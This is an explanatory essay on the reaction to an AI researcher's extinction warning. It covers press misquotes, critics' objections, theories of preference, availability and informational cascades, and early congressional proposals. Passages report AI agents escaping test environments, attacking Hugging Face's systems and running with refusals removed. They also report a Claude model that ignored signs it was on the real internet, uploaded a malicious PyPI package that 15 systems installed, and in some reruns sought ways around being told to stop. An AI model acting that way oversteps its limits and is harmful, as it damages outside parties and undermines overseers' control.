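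*Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) misquoted Coxon's timeline. He had written "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away, and the headline more than doubled that. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Coxon had said the technology was "gambling with our lives". He had said that about the companies, which, unlike the technology, can decide to stop.

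The Associated Press made a subtler mistake about the summer's incidents when it wrote that both companies' models had "broken out of testing environments". OpenAI's had, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open by mistake.

TMZ came closest to inventing a deadline. In its headline on 11 September, it promised that Coxon would reveal *when* robots could wipe out the human race, and it began the article by saying that he was telling readers how much time they had left. Coxon had given a 10 per cent chance over ten years, not a date. If people remember him as having predicted the end of the world by 2030, they will think he was wrong when 2031 arrives. But his figure implies a 90 per cent chance of survival, so surviving would prove very little about whether the danger had been real.

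After the episode, Davila Montenegro proposed that editors keep words such as "could" in headlines and make clear near the top whether a claim comes from an experiment, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario. Under the proposal, they would also explain whether a probability is someone's judgement or the output of a specified model. Keeping "could" would not have been enough for HotHardware, which did so but got the rest wrong.

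### Whether Coxon is qualified to say this

Several critics thought Coxon had too little experience to be so sure. The political scientist Ian Bremmer made this objection and misstated how long Coxon had worked at the company, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number of weeks. Four months is a short time to judge a company, and Coxon had never worked on safety.

This is a reasonable objection to Coxon's judgement of Anthropic. It is much weaker against his report of what AI developers believe, because Hubinger and other staff confirmed that report, and their confirmation doesn't depend on how long he worked there. Marcus also objected to attacks on Coxon's character, including a thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

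Marcus's distinction is more useful than the argument over dates. He accepts Coxon's account of what people at these companies think, but sees less reason to believe that they understand how the world works outside their technical field. An expert in training models may be a good judge of how fast models are improving, but whether a pathogen could reach every human settlement is a question for people in other fields.

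### The case against extinction

Marcus's main objection is that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how every human being would die. He says he has never seen people in Coxon's camp do this with any sophistication. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Nate Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He adds that such writers know nothing about war, though they are in effect imagining one between humans and machines.

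Nathan Hamiel, who writes the blog Perilous Tech, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026). He advises people to ask "how" whenever anyone predicts extinction by AI, because he says the answers never contain specifics. That is too strong, since "AI 2027" gives specifics, down to the chemical spray. The psychologist Steven Pinker has the opposite complaint, and opens his November essay with the chemical spray passage under the heading "Really? Really?" He is arguing against the forecast and one of its writers, Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The essay is part of the same autumn's argument, but it grew out of a dispute between the two men, not Coxon's resignation.

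People who worry about extinction usually reply that nobody needs to know the method in advance. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. Hamiel has already dismissed a version of this answer, that a super-powerful AI will "figure it out", as "magic, not technology".

The chess comparison shows that the lack of a specific plan for how AI would kill everyone is not evidence of safety. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and the grandmaster only has to trap one king. Killing everyone is far harder, and a lack of intelligence might not be the main obstacle. The comparison works better for Coxon's more immediate worry, that people will lose control of AI, because an AI could bring that about in many ways without having to reach every village.

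Hamiel partly accepts this. He points out that a survey by AI Impacts lumps extinction together with human disempowerment, and he puts the probability of disempowerment above zero. He also quotes a report on extinction risk from the research organisation RAND. Its researchers could not show in any scenario that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but they "could not rule out the possibility". Hamiel thinks people use sentences like that one to inflate minuscule probabilities. But RAND's sentence gives no probability, whether minuscule or 10 per cent.

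His weakest claim is that there is no evidence today of AI improving itself. Three days before his piece appeared, Amodei had written that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Self-improvement is therefore no longer purely speculative, though the evidence does not show that it will become a runaway process.

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, objects that engineering takes more than intelligence, because someone has to act on real objects and reason about how they behave. Robots cannot do this today, and he sees no sign that they will on the timescale Coxon and Hubinger have in mind. He adds that machines have only the power over the physical world that people allow them.

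The last claim is already doubtful for computers, because Hugging Face had not allowed OpenAI's agents to enter its systems. It is stronger for physical objects, because a hostile AI without capable robots would have to get people to do its work, perhaps by paying or deceiving them. That is possible, but people can refuse, make mistakes or call the police, and a plan to kill everyone would give them many chances to do so.

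### Fear, and numbers for it

Cantrill begins his essay by confessing to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a room full of students writing term papers and shouted that a computer virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and switched off their machines, and some lost their work. When the pranksters tried to explain, some of the students did not believe them.

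He concludes that the public has to trust experts, because nobody can understand every technology, and that experts abuse this trust when they spread more fear than the evidence supports. Fear, he says, also spreads faster than any evidence that follows it. Eventually the number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence", even if most of them picked up the fear from someone else. He thinks Coxon passed the fear on but did not start it.

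The story is a poor match for Coxon's case in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon believes what he says. An expert who sincerely expects a disaster would also abuse the public's trust by keeping quiet. But Cantrill is right that sincerity isn't evidence, and his worry about frightened experts copying one another would matter even if they were all honest.

He also made a mistake himself, writing that Coxon had claimed a probability above 10 per cent and that Hubinger had then agreed. The figure was Hubinger's. Cantrill restated it for parents, saying that a newborn would have a greater than one in ten chance of being killed by AI before starting middle school.

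Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people at AI companies should stop putting numbers on existential risk from AI. He says most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare and populations to study during the Covid pandemic, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The figure is therefore a personal degree of belief. Gold accepts that such numbers can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but he calls it "wildly irresponsible" to announce one to the public.

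Davila Montenegro is right about where the number comes from. His remark that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years' professional experience adds little, because if nobody has relevant evidence, a 40-year career would not supply it. Young programmers are also not the only people who make such estimates. He cites a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 AI researchers, many of whom gave meaningful probabilities to outcomes as bad as extinction. As he points out, even a large survey of guesses measures opinion, not how often such outcomes occur.

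But Gold's remedy would leave the public knowing less. Until Coxon gave TMZ a figure, nobody could tell what probability he meant by "could". It would be better to keep the numbers and call them personal judgements, and better still to add, as Davila Montenegro suggests, what observations would change them. Neither Hubinger's post nor TMZ's account of Coxon's estimate lists any such observations.

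### What the companies' admissions imply

Newport was less concerned with whether Coxon was right than with what his colleagues should do if they meant what they said. Employees of a company had announced that its product might kill everyone, and they were still building it. Newport argued that they should stop if they believed this, and that if they didn't, they had frightened the public for nothing. The argument does not depend on how great the danger really is.

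He then tried to identify what they should stop. An agent of this kind is an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. Millions of software developers use such agents every day without alarm. Newport cites a scan by OpenAI of tens of millions of records from coding agents, which found no high-severity incidents. The agents involved in the summer's attacks differed in four ways:

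- they had tools and information made for hacking;
- their makers had removed the model's refusals;
- few or no checks limited the actions they could carry out;
- they ran for long periods, sometimes days, without human supervision.

Anthropic's figures fit his view that the problems are concentrated in a narrow class of systems. Gonzales reports that the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incident as severe as the four it had already identified, all of which came from cybersecurity tests.

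Coxon's former colleagues can reply that less careful companies would build the technology if they stopped, an argument he had already rejected. Newport's proposal also has a practical difficulty. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards to find out how dangerous the models could be, and a company that never did so would know less about what a thief or a hostile government could do with the same model. This is a good reason to run such tests in properly closed environments, but it doesn't justify making the agents ever more powerful.

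### A warning without instructions

When a friend, an arts reporter, asked Emily Forlini what to do about the apocalypse, Forlini complained that Coxon had given neither the friend nor anyone else an answer. He named no project to shut down, no executive who should resign and no law for Congress to pass. Nor did he produce emails or screenshots showing leaders ignoring a danger. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, similarly told readers that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing private about their practices. Taylor Lorenz feared that a frightened public with no facts to act on would end up with "terrible policy".

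Coxon wrote the thread's final appeal for researchers, who can act on it, and his proposal about recursive self-improvement is specific enough for two companies to discuss. But Forlini's criticism of the thread still holds for ordinary readers. It was other people on social media, not Coxon, who sensibly suggested that these readers call their legislators.

The lack of evidence mattered less because the companies were publishing some themselves. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic released a fuller assessment of its models' break-ins. According to Gonzales, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said Claude seemed to believe the real systems were part of an exercise. It now acknowledged that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

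The new assessment found that models had discounted signs that they were on the real internet and had carried on despite the possible harm. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Stronger hints that the system was real made little difference to the model's behaviour. In reruns where researchers told it plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped and never repeated the upload, but in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a way to simulate the upload instead.

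This is the kind of detail Forlini wanted, and it supports Coxon's claim that companies don't fully control their models. It does not show that executives ignored warnings. Forlini did see one advantage in Coxon's vagueness, which was that other employees might find it easier to speak up if the first to do so had not set a high standard of proof.

### Whether alarm sells AI

Marcus and Hamiel both argue that talk of extinction makes AI companies richer, and their argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Marcus thinks that ten years of such talk has mainly benefited the leading developers, because whenever someone says that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Hamiel calls it the "human extinction humble brag", because saying that a technology could wipe out humanity implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors. He adds that rivals then have to join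 in, because if Altman warned of extinction and Amodei did not, people would think OpenAI had the better models.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, makes a related charge. Ramkumar explained on PBS that Sacks accuses companies such as Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to raise money and shape the rules in their own favour.

The timing made people more suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October, according to Nolan. OpenAI was preparing an offering, probably for the following year, that would reportedly value it at more than $1 trillion.

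Coxon usually answers that he left before his Anthropic shares vested, which is a good response to the accusation that he was personally drumming up business. But Marcus's argument is about the effect of the warnings, which can raise a company's value even if the person giving them is honest and doesn't intend it.

There are better reasons to doubt that it happened here. The Journal's first story about the resignation had already reported that Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation, so the thread can't have produced that figure. Both companies must also tell investors about the risks in the prospectus for a share offering, and Nolan thought these might include existential ones. A buyer who took Coxon seriously would have to consider that governments might halt the company's work. The warning would raise the price only if buyers believed that the technology was immensely powerful and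 that neither the danger nor regulators would hinder the company.

Some investors may well think like that, but Marcus doesn't separate their enthusiasm from the ordinary reason to invest in these companies, that their products sell. Hamiel says the companies were "doubling down" on the story when they could have tried to silence Coxon, but his example is Hubinger's post, which gave Hubinger's own estimate. The companies themselves said little about the thread.

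Coxon gained from the episode even without the shares. He became famous in a day, and Gizmodo expected him to have more job options than he had the week before. Both careers he mentioned to WIRED, commentary and outside auditing, would benefit from public concern about AI. That is a reason to check what he says in future, but these gains could explain his resignation only if he had foreseen an enormous audience.

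## The preference cascade claim and how such cascades work

On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that a preference cascade had already been under way. He said that people who thought AI might well kill everyone were finally admitting it, and that Coxon had turned the cascade into an avalanche. This is right only if many people had been hiding their fear and began to voice it because others did. Social scientists have studied such chains since the 1970s, and their models show how one resignation could start one. They have also described chains in which nobody was hiding anything, and those can look much the same from outside.

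### Whose cascade Mowshowitz meant

Mowshowitz's clearest examples of the cascade were people at AI companies. He said a key part of it was Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic saying more and more loudly that alignment was not under control. He also used the idea more loosely, writing that everyone was now saying it out loud, and he thought a bill to ban superintelligence suddenly had some prospect of passing. But he did not count every worried person as part of the cascade. He listed Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, separately from the people Coxon had prompted to speak out.

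The claim fits company staff much better than the general public. Axios described an online panic that began when "millions discovered" that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. People who had only just learned of the danger could not have been hiding an earlier opinion about it.

Even among staff, Hubinger is a poor example, since he had published his worries long before. OpenAI's Dean Ball is a better one. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Ball published what Mowshowitz called a mea culpa. As Mowshowitz understood it, Ball had been playing down real worries about AI that he had held for some time, and Mowshowitz wanted to know which of Ball's earlier criticisms he still endorsed. But Mowshowitz also said that Ball had not expected superintelligence until very recently, so Ball had partly changed his mind as well as revealed worries he already had.

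Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic's employees rarely dissented in public and treated internal debate as a substitute. This supports his case, because a worried researcher at another company could not have known how many people at Anthropic felt the same way. But he had also heard, second-hand, that a surprising number of people there thought they had alignment under control. If so, some of the employees who stayed silent weren't worried.

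By November he was describing something closer to learning. After another week of computer failures connected with AI, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that readers could see why "more and more people are realizing" how fast things were moving, which implies that those people had not known it before, or at least had not taken it in. A week later, in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gave thanks for those who were "increasingly rallying" to the cause, which could describe people who had just found their courage or had just become convinced. He did not withdraw the September claim in either remark, but both allow for another explanation.

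Other writers described the same events differently. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, wrote that Coxon had stumbled into a "powder keg", totally unaware of what would follow, and that the story spread because "fear sells". Bryan Cantrill called it contagion. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme, was unusually open on the AI apocalypse, and that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly". These descriptions imply different things about what people believed. The powder keg could stand for fear that people had been hiding, while contagion implies that they picked up a new fear from others, and the wisdom of crowds depends on people having judged for themselves.

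### Preference falsification

The theory behind Mowshowitz's term comes from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), Kuran asked why some of the largest revolutions in history had surprised almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. He argued that people who come to dislike a government hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak. The government therefore seems secure until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, and then support for the government collapses.

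Kuran called this hiding "preference falsification" and wrote a book about it, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The term means saying in public something other than what one privately thinks, because of social pressure. One of his examples is a guest who praises a host's decor while disliking it. The guest does more than keep quiet, because the praise misleads everyone else there about what people think of the decor.

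In Kuran's model, a person deciding what to say weighs the effect on the outcome, their reputation, and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. The effect on the outcome hardly counts, because one voice rarely changes what a large group does. Reputation brings rewards and punishments from other people, which depend on how many people are on each side. People speak honestly once the discomfort outweighs the punishment they expect. As more people do, the expected punishment shrinks, so most people have some level of public support at which they will join in.

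An employee's tipping point can therefore fall because private worry grows, which makes silence more uncomfortable, or because speaking becomes safer. Resigning made speaking much safer for Coxon, because Anthropic could no longer dismiss him or pass him over. Hubinger and Samuel Marks still worked there when they agreed with him, so their posts gave colleagues better evidence of what the company would tolerate than his did.

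Coxon's complaint that executives hide their fear from the press is an accusation of this kind, but it concerns a belief about danger rather than a preference about what to do. Kuran uses a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one believes to be true. The difference matters here because someone can privately fear extinction and still sincerely want to keep building AI, as Dario Amodei does. Even if everyone who hides such fears admitted them, they might not support a slowdown, let alone a ban.

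Kuran's best-known case is the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, which he analysed in *Now Out of Never* (1991). About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The security forces did not shoot, and within weeks the crowds were several times as large. In a survey a few months later, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Kuran also drew on confidential surveys of young East Germans, which had recorded falling commitment to the regime before anyone marched. These surveys are the kind of evidence required to support his theory, because they measured private opinion beforehand, away from the pressure to conform.

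Statements made afterwards are much less useful. Kuran pointed out that a revolution looks inevitable in hindsight because it exposes so many previously unnoticed grievances. It also gives former supporters of the old order a reason to claim that they were always against it. The same caution applies to an AI researcher who wrote in mid-September that they had been frightened for years. That may well be true, but a message or blog post from before September would be better evidence.

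### The arithmetic of thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out the mechanics a decade earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

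If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1 any more, so nobody follows and the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, and their average thresholds differ by a hundredth of a person. Yet Granovetter noted that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as one disturbed troublemaker watched by solid citizens.

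The general rule is short. Let x be the share of people who are already acting, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is at most x. If F(x) is larger than x, more people are willing to act than have done so, and the number grows. It stops growing when

x = F(x).

In the original crowd, F(x) stays above x until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd, F(0.01) is 0.01, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, so the process stops at 1 per cent. If any other person had thrown a stone for reasons of their own, the remaining 98 would have followed.

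Granovetter showed that these jumps don't depend on such a tidy list of thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary, is 12, about 4 people end up acting. If it is 13, essentially everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has a few more people who will act early.

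A company can have the same sort of gap. In a hypothetical one, 2 per cent of employees would warn the public about AI whatever anyone else did, 30 per cent would do so once 5 per cent had, 40 per cent would do so once 30 per cent had, and 28 per cent never would. At first, only the 2 per cent speak. Then some event persuades another 3 per cent, who would otherwise never have spoken. The total reaches 5 per cent, so the 30 per cent group joins. That brings the total to 35 per cent, so the 40 per cent group joins too. The process stops with 75 per cent of the staff speaking, though almost nobody's private opinion has to change. If the event had persuaded only 2 per cent, the total would have stopped at 4 per cent.

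A few credible speakers can be enough to tip a group like this. Granovetter allowed for people who give friends more weight than strangers, and employees presumably give the head of alignment science more weight than a new recruit. If colleagues give Hubinger's post the weight of twenty ordinary ones, it can carry them past a gap that would otherwise take twenty new recruits to fill. Newport, who was hostile to all this, reacted in a similar way. He found Coxon's claims unremarkable because he remembered a former OpenAI engineer who was sure in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away, but the replies from Hubinger and Marks shocked him.

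Respected speakers can also lower other people's thresholds by showing that nothing bad happens to those who speak. Amodei did this most effectively when he sided with Coxon on 13 September. After that, Anthropic employees who endorsed Coxon were agreeing with their chief executive, so earlier posts are better evidence of hidden fear than later ones. The pressure may even have reversed, giving employees who thought the danger exaggerated a reason to keep quiet. Kuran's theory allows for this, since a cascade can leave a new set of people hiding what they think.

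The chain of public statements by named staff seems to have stopped early, after drawing in some prominent people who gave it far more influence than their number would suggest. CNN counted dozens of supporters across the industry. Andrew Trask's figures for the July letter imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees, so even 100 named supporters from those two companies would be well under 1 per cent of their staff. The July letter drew far more people, with nearly 900 signatures from the two companies on its first day. Reporters probably missed many posts, and employees may have become franker with friends and colleagues in ways nobody can count.

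The threshold model is hard to test as an explanation because nobody can see thresholds in advance, and some set of thresholds will fit almost any outcome. If Anthropic's staff said little when Mrinank Sharma left in February and much more in September, a believer in the model can say that the thresholds had shifted slightly, and a sceptic can't easily disprove it. Granovetter also didn't tie the model to hidden opinions. He applied it to strikes, rumours and the spread of new technologies as well as riots, and people may wait for others because they are afraid, want company or think the others know something. The model predicts a sudden burst of speech whatever their reason for waiting.

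### Repetition

Kuran also helped develop one of the main alternatives. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how fear of a danger can grow because people keep hearing about it. They built on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. As a claim about a danger spreads, more people recall it, find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it even easier to recall. Social pressure reinforces this process, because anyone who doubts the danger risks looking callous.

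One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, on the site of an old chemical dump. Alarm about it in 1978 led to evacuations and helped produce a costly national law on toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argued that studies never confirmed most of the feared harm to health. They used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who understand this process and try to set it off. Coxon's friends in the group chat and the advocates who shared the thread in its first minutes would fit the term, which doesn't imply dishonesty. Kuran and Sunstein also accepted that such a cascade can draw attention to a danger that is real and neglected.

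The public's reaction to Coxon fits this account better than the staff's does. The story included a memorable sentence about everyone dying, which headlines repeated for days, along with comparisons to "Terminator" and a recent real incident with rogue agents. Coxon's third post, which contained the sentence, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. That was less than a fifth of the opening post's total by then, so many people who knew the sentence had probably come across it in a retelling.

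Hubinger and his colleagues, on the other hand, had thought about extinction for years and worked on the problem every day, so they didn't need headlines to bring it to mind. Repeated coverage might still have affected how they felt about it, since a danger discussed calmly at work can seem more immediate when it is on television every evening.

### Copying other people's conclusions

Another kind of chain can form without fear, when people sensibly set aside their own evidence in favor of what others have said. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an informational cascade in a 1992 paper on fads, fashion and custom. In *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights*, Brown (2026) reviews the three decades of research since then and reports that such cascades compromise the work of managers, surgeons and investors, among others.

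Suppose, for example, that a technology is either dangerous or safe, and that each is equally likely before anyone studies it. People study it privately, and each study gives the right answer two times in three. They then announce their verdicts in turn, each having heard the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own study.

1. The first person's study suggests danger, so the first person says "dangerous". The odds of danger are now 2 to 1.
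2. The second person's study also suggests danger, which doubles the odds to 4 to 1, and the second person says "dangerous" too.
3. The third person's study suggests safety. This halves the odds, but they are still 2 to 1 in favour of danger, so the third person also says "dangerous".

The third person would have said "dangerous" whatever the study had found. The fourth person can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third verdict and are in the same position as the third person. Everyone from here on says "dangerous", and the odds an outsider should infer from the whole crowd stay at 4 to 1, however many people join it.

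If the technology is safe, the crowd in this example still settles on "dangerous" one time in five. A majority vote among a hundred people who each reported the result of their own study would be wrong well under one time in a thousand. This difference is the problem with Fortune's remark about the wisdom of crowds. Nine experts who each worked out the danger for themselves are much stronger evidence than nine who deferred to the first two, but the headline on Zeteo's list of nine would be the same in either case.

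One trusted person can also reverse such a unanimous crowd, even if it contains thousands of people. Suppose someone whose studies are known by everyone to be right nine times in ten finds that the technology is safe. The odds of danger drop from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9. The next person will then say "safe" even if their own study suggests danger, because that study only doubles the odds, to 8 to 9.

The same protests can support both theories. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied the same Leipzig marches as Kuran. Kuran thought that people who already hated the regime joined when it became safer. In Lohmann's account, onlookers also learned from the turnout how bad the regime was, and some came to think worse of it. If experts still disagree about how much each process mattered in a revolution that scholars have studied for decades,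 a few weeks of posts on X are unlikely to settle the question for AI.

The informational account seems weak for the safety researchers who supported Coxon. In the model, people see others' verdicts but not their reasons, whereas these researchers had read each other's arguments and run their own experiments. The account is more convincing for people who can't check the arguments, such as employees in other departments, journalists and most of the public. They can reasonably defer to the most senior researchers when they hear that those researchers are the most worried, as Marks claimed. Cantrill's complaint about contagious fear among experts applies here too.

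### New evidence

People may also have changed their minds in response to an event. If a thousand researchers read in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, many of them might have independently become more worried in the same week. Their posts would then cluster and look like a chain reaction. When members of a group behave alike, it can be hard to tell whether they are influencing one another or reacting to the same event. Economists call this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski.

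Several people described their own change in this way. Roose wrote that for years he had taken comfort in thinking that AI systems would become more virtuous as they became smarter, and had assumed the more capable models would keep badly behaved ones in check. The summer's incidents undermined both beliefs. Gary Marcus moved closer to supporting a pause after learning that OpenAI's agents had used another message board before the attack. Aidan Clark posted his doubts before Coxon did, so he can't have been following him.

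Paul Christiano gave the most explicit account. He based his warning about losing control of AI on recent growth in capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment, and he put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He had published gloomy estimates years earlier, so he was reporting that he thought the danger had come closer rather than revealing a view he had kept secret.

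Stated reasons aren't conclusive, because "The evidence changed" is more dignified than "I was afraid to tell you", and a person may not know which is true. New evidence and hidden fear can also work together. The Hugging Face incident could have made many employees somewhat more worried and left a few of them willing to speak, which could then have made it easier for the rest. That would be partly persuasion and partly a preference cascade, and it seems to me the most likely description of what happened among the AI companies' staff.

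### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations differ most in what they imply about private belief, which is also the hardest thing to observe.

| Explanation | Private belief | Public speech | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cascade | People were already worried, and their views change little | Jumps towards what people privately think, and may overshoot | A long time, unless speaking becomes costly again |
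| Availability cascade | Worry rises with exposure to the story, without new facts | Rises and falls with news coverage | Fades as attention moves on, though laws passed meanwhile may remain |
| Informational cascade | People move towards the verdicts they have heard, but hold them loosely | Converges quickly after a few early statements | Until a trusted person or a new fact contradicts it |
| Persuasion by evidence | Worry rises after particular events, even in people who heard nobody else speak | Follows private belief | As long as the evidence holds up |

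A preference cascade should last because people can't easily forget what they have learned about one another. An employee who learns that half the team is frightened will still know it if everyone goes politely quiet again. Employers could restore some of the silence by punishing people who speak, but employees would know the silence was a pretence.

The amount of public talk is therefore a poor guide to whether the change has lasted. In early November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #193* that he was grateful for "the relative quiet", which he thought might be due to the American elections. He seems to have meant the news in general. But even if people had stopped talking about extinction, this could have been because fears driven by headlines had faded with them, or because researchers who had already said publicly that they were frightened had little reason to repeat it.

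The autumn's events also made it harder to test which views would last. In the same issue, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had warned prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis later that month, and by 3 December Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, was writing that AI companies and the US government had jointly appealed for the world to change its cryptography rapidly. People who were still worried in December might have been reacting to any of these events rather than to anything they had heard or admitted in September.

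Surveying the same employees anonymously, with the same questions, in, say, June and October would be a much better test. It would strongly support Mowshowitz if their private estimates of the danger had barely changed but far more of them were willing to give those estimates under their own names. If the estimates had risen sharply, most of the change would need another explanation, and the survey could include a question about whether the rise came after the Hugging Face reports or after the thread.

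## What politicians and governments did

American politicians began responding the day after Coxon posted the thread, and by 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action on AI. President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance rejected a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed the most far-reaching measure, a ban on superintelligence, five days before the thread. By early December more leaders were talking about keeping AI under human control, but few new laws had resulted.

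### The first 48 hours

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, leads the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI safety researchers. Lichtenberg quotes him calling the risk "scary as hell". On television's The View, he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). He also said Elon Musk had told him AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, according to the headline of TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Musk had given that range in public since 2024.

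Cruz's alarm is more surprising than Musk's number, because in 2025 Cruz championed an unsuccessful attempt to keep the states from regulating AI. If Musk's estimate already worried him then, he fits the idea of a preference cascade better than most of the politicians who spoke up that week. But his record doesn't show that he was hiding anything, since a senator can fear a catastrophe and still prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones.

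Sanders, an independent from Vermont, responded on 9 September, writing that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, a point close to Coxon's own. *‘Gambling with our lives’: former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development.

Within about two days of the thread, a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg did not name either politician, and neither was announcing government policy.

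Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries that same week to put in place "cast-iron guarantees" for AI safety "before it is too late". Huamani presented this as part of a wider call for caution and did not connect it with Coxon. Türk may have spoken before the thread appeared. His office can't require any country to act.

The link to Coxon is much clearer in Congress. Solender (2026) wrote in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had "kicked off the frenzy", and that the members who then demanded action were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Lichtenberg thought no earlier warning had produced such an immediate and bipartisan response. However, the main bills that members promoted predated the thread. One of them, which Common Dreams described alongside Sanders's plan, offered companies only voluntary guidance.

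| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Public before the thread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers build a human-activated off switch into AI systems | Yes |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidance on using AI agents safely | Yes, from 3 September |
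| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Yes, from 3 September, though without its full text |
| Special session on AI | Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | Convene Congress to discuss AI and the country's future | No |
| AI select committee | Sen. Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Create a bipartisan committee devoted to AI | No, though Lieu had pitched the idea privately |

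The two proposals that came after the thread, a special session and a new committee, would give legislators somewhere to discuss AI but would place no limits on companies. Solender's sources thought the committee had a decent chance, although some members worried that it would intrude on the jurisdiction of existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had not decided whether to pursue it.

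Not everyone who supported the committee was alarmed. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but backed the committee because it would save staff from having to learn about AI themselves. The lawmaker would say this only anonymously, so by the end of that week at least one politician may have found it awkward to express doubt about the danger.

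Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time on a bill about data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about dealing with AI in 2027. Representative Greg Landsman thought regulating AI should be easier than reducing the national debt, because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". But the industry wanted outside evaluators and shared standards, which are much easier to agree on than the ban Sanders wanted.

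### Trump, Vance and the case against slowing down

On 10 September reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was worried about losing the AI race, in which he thought the United States led China by about a year. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official also dismissed the warning as a doom loop.

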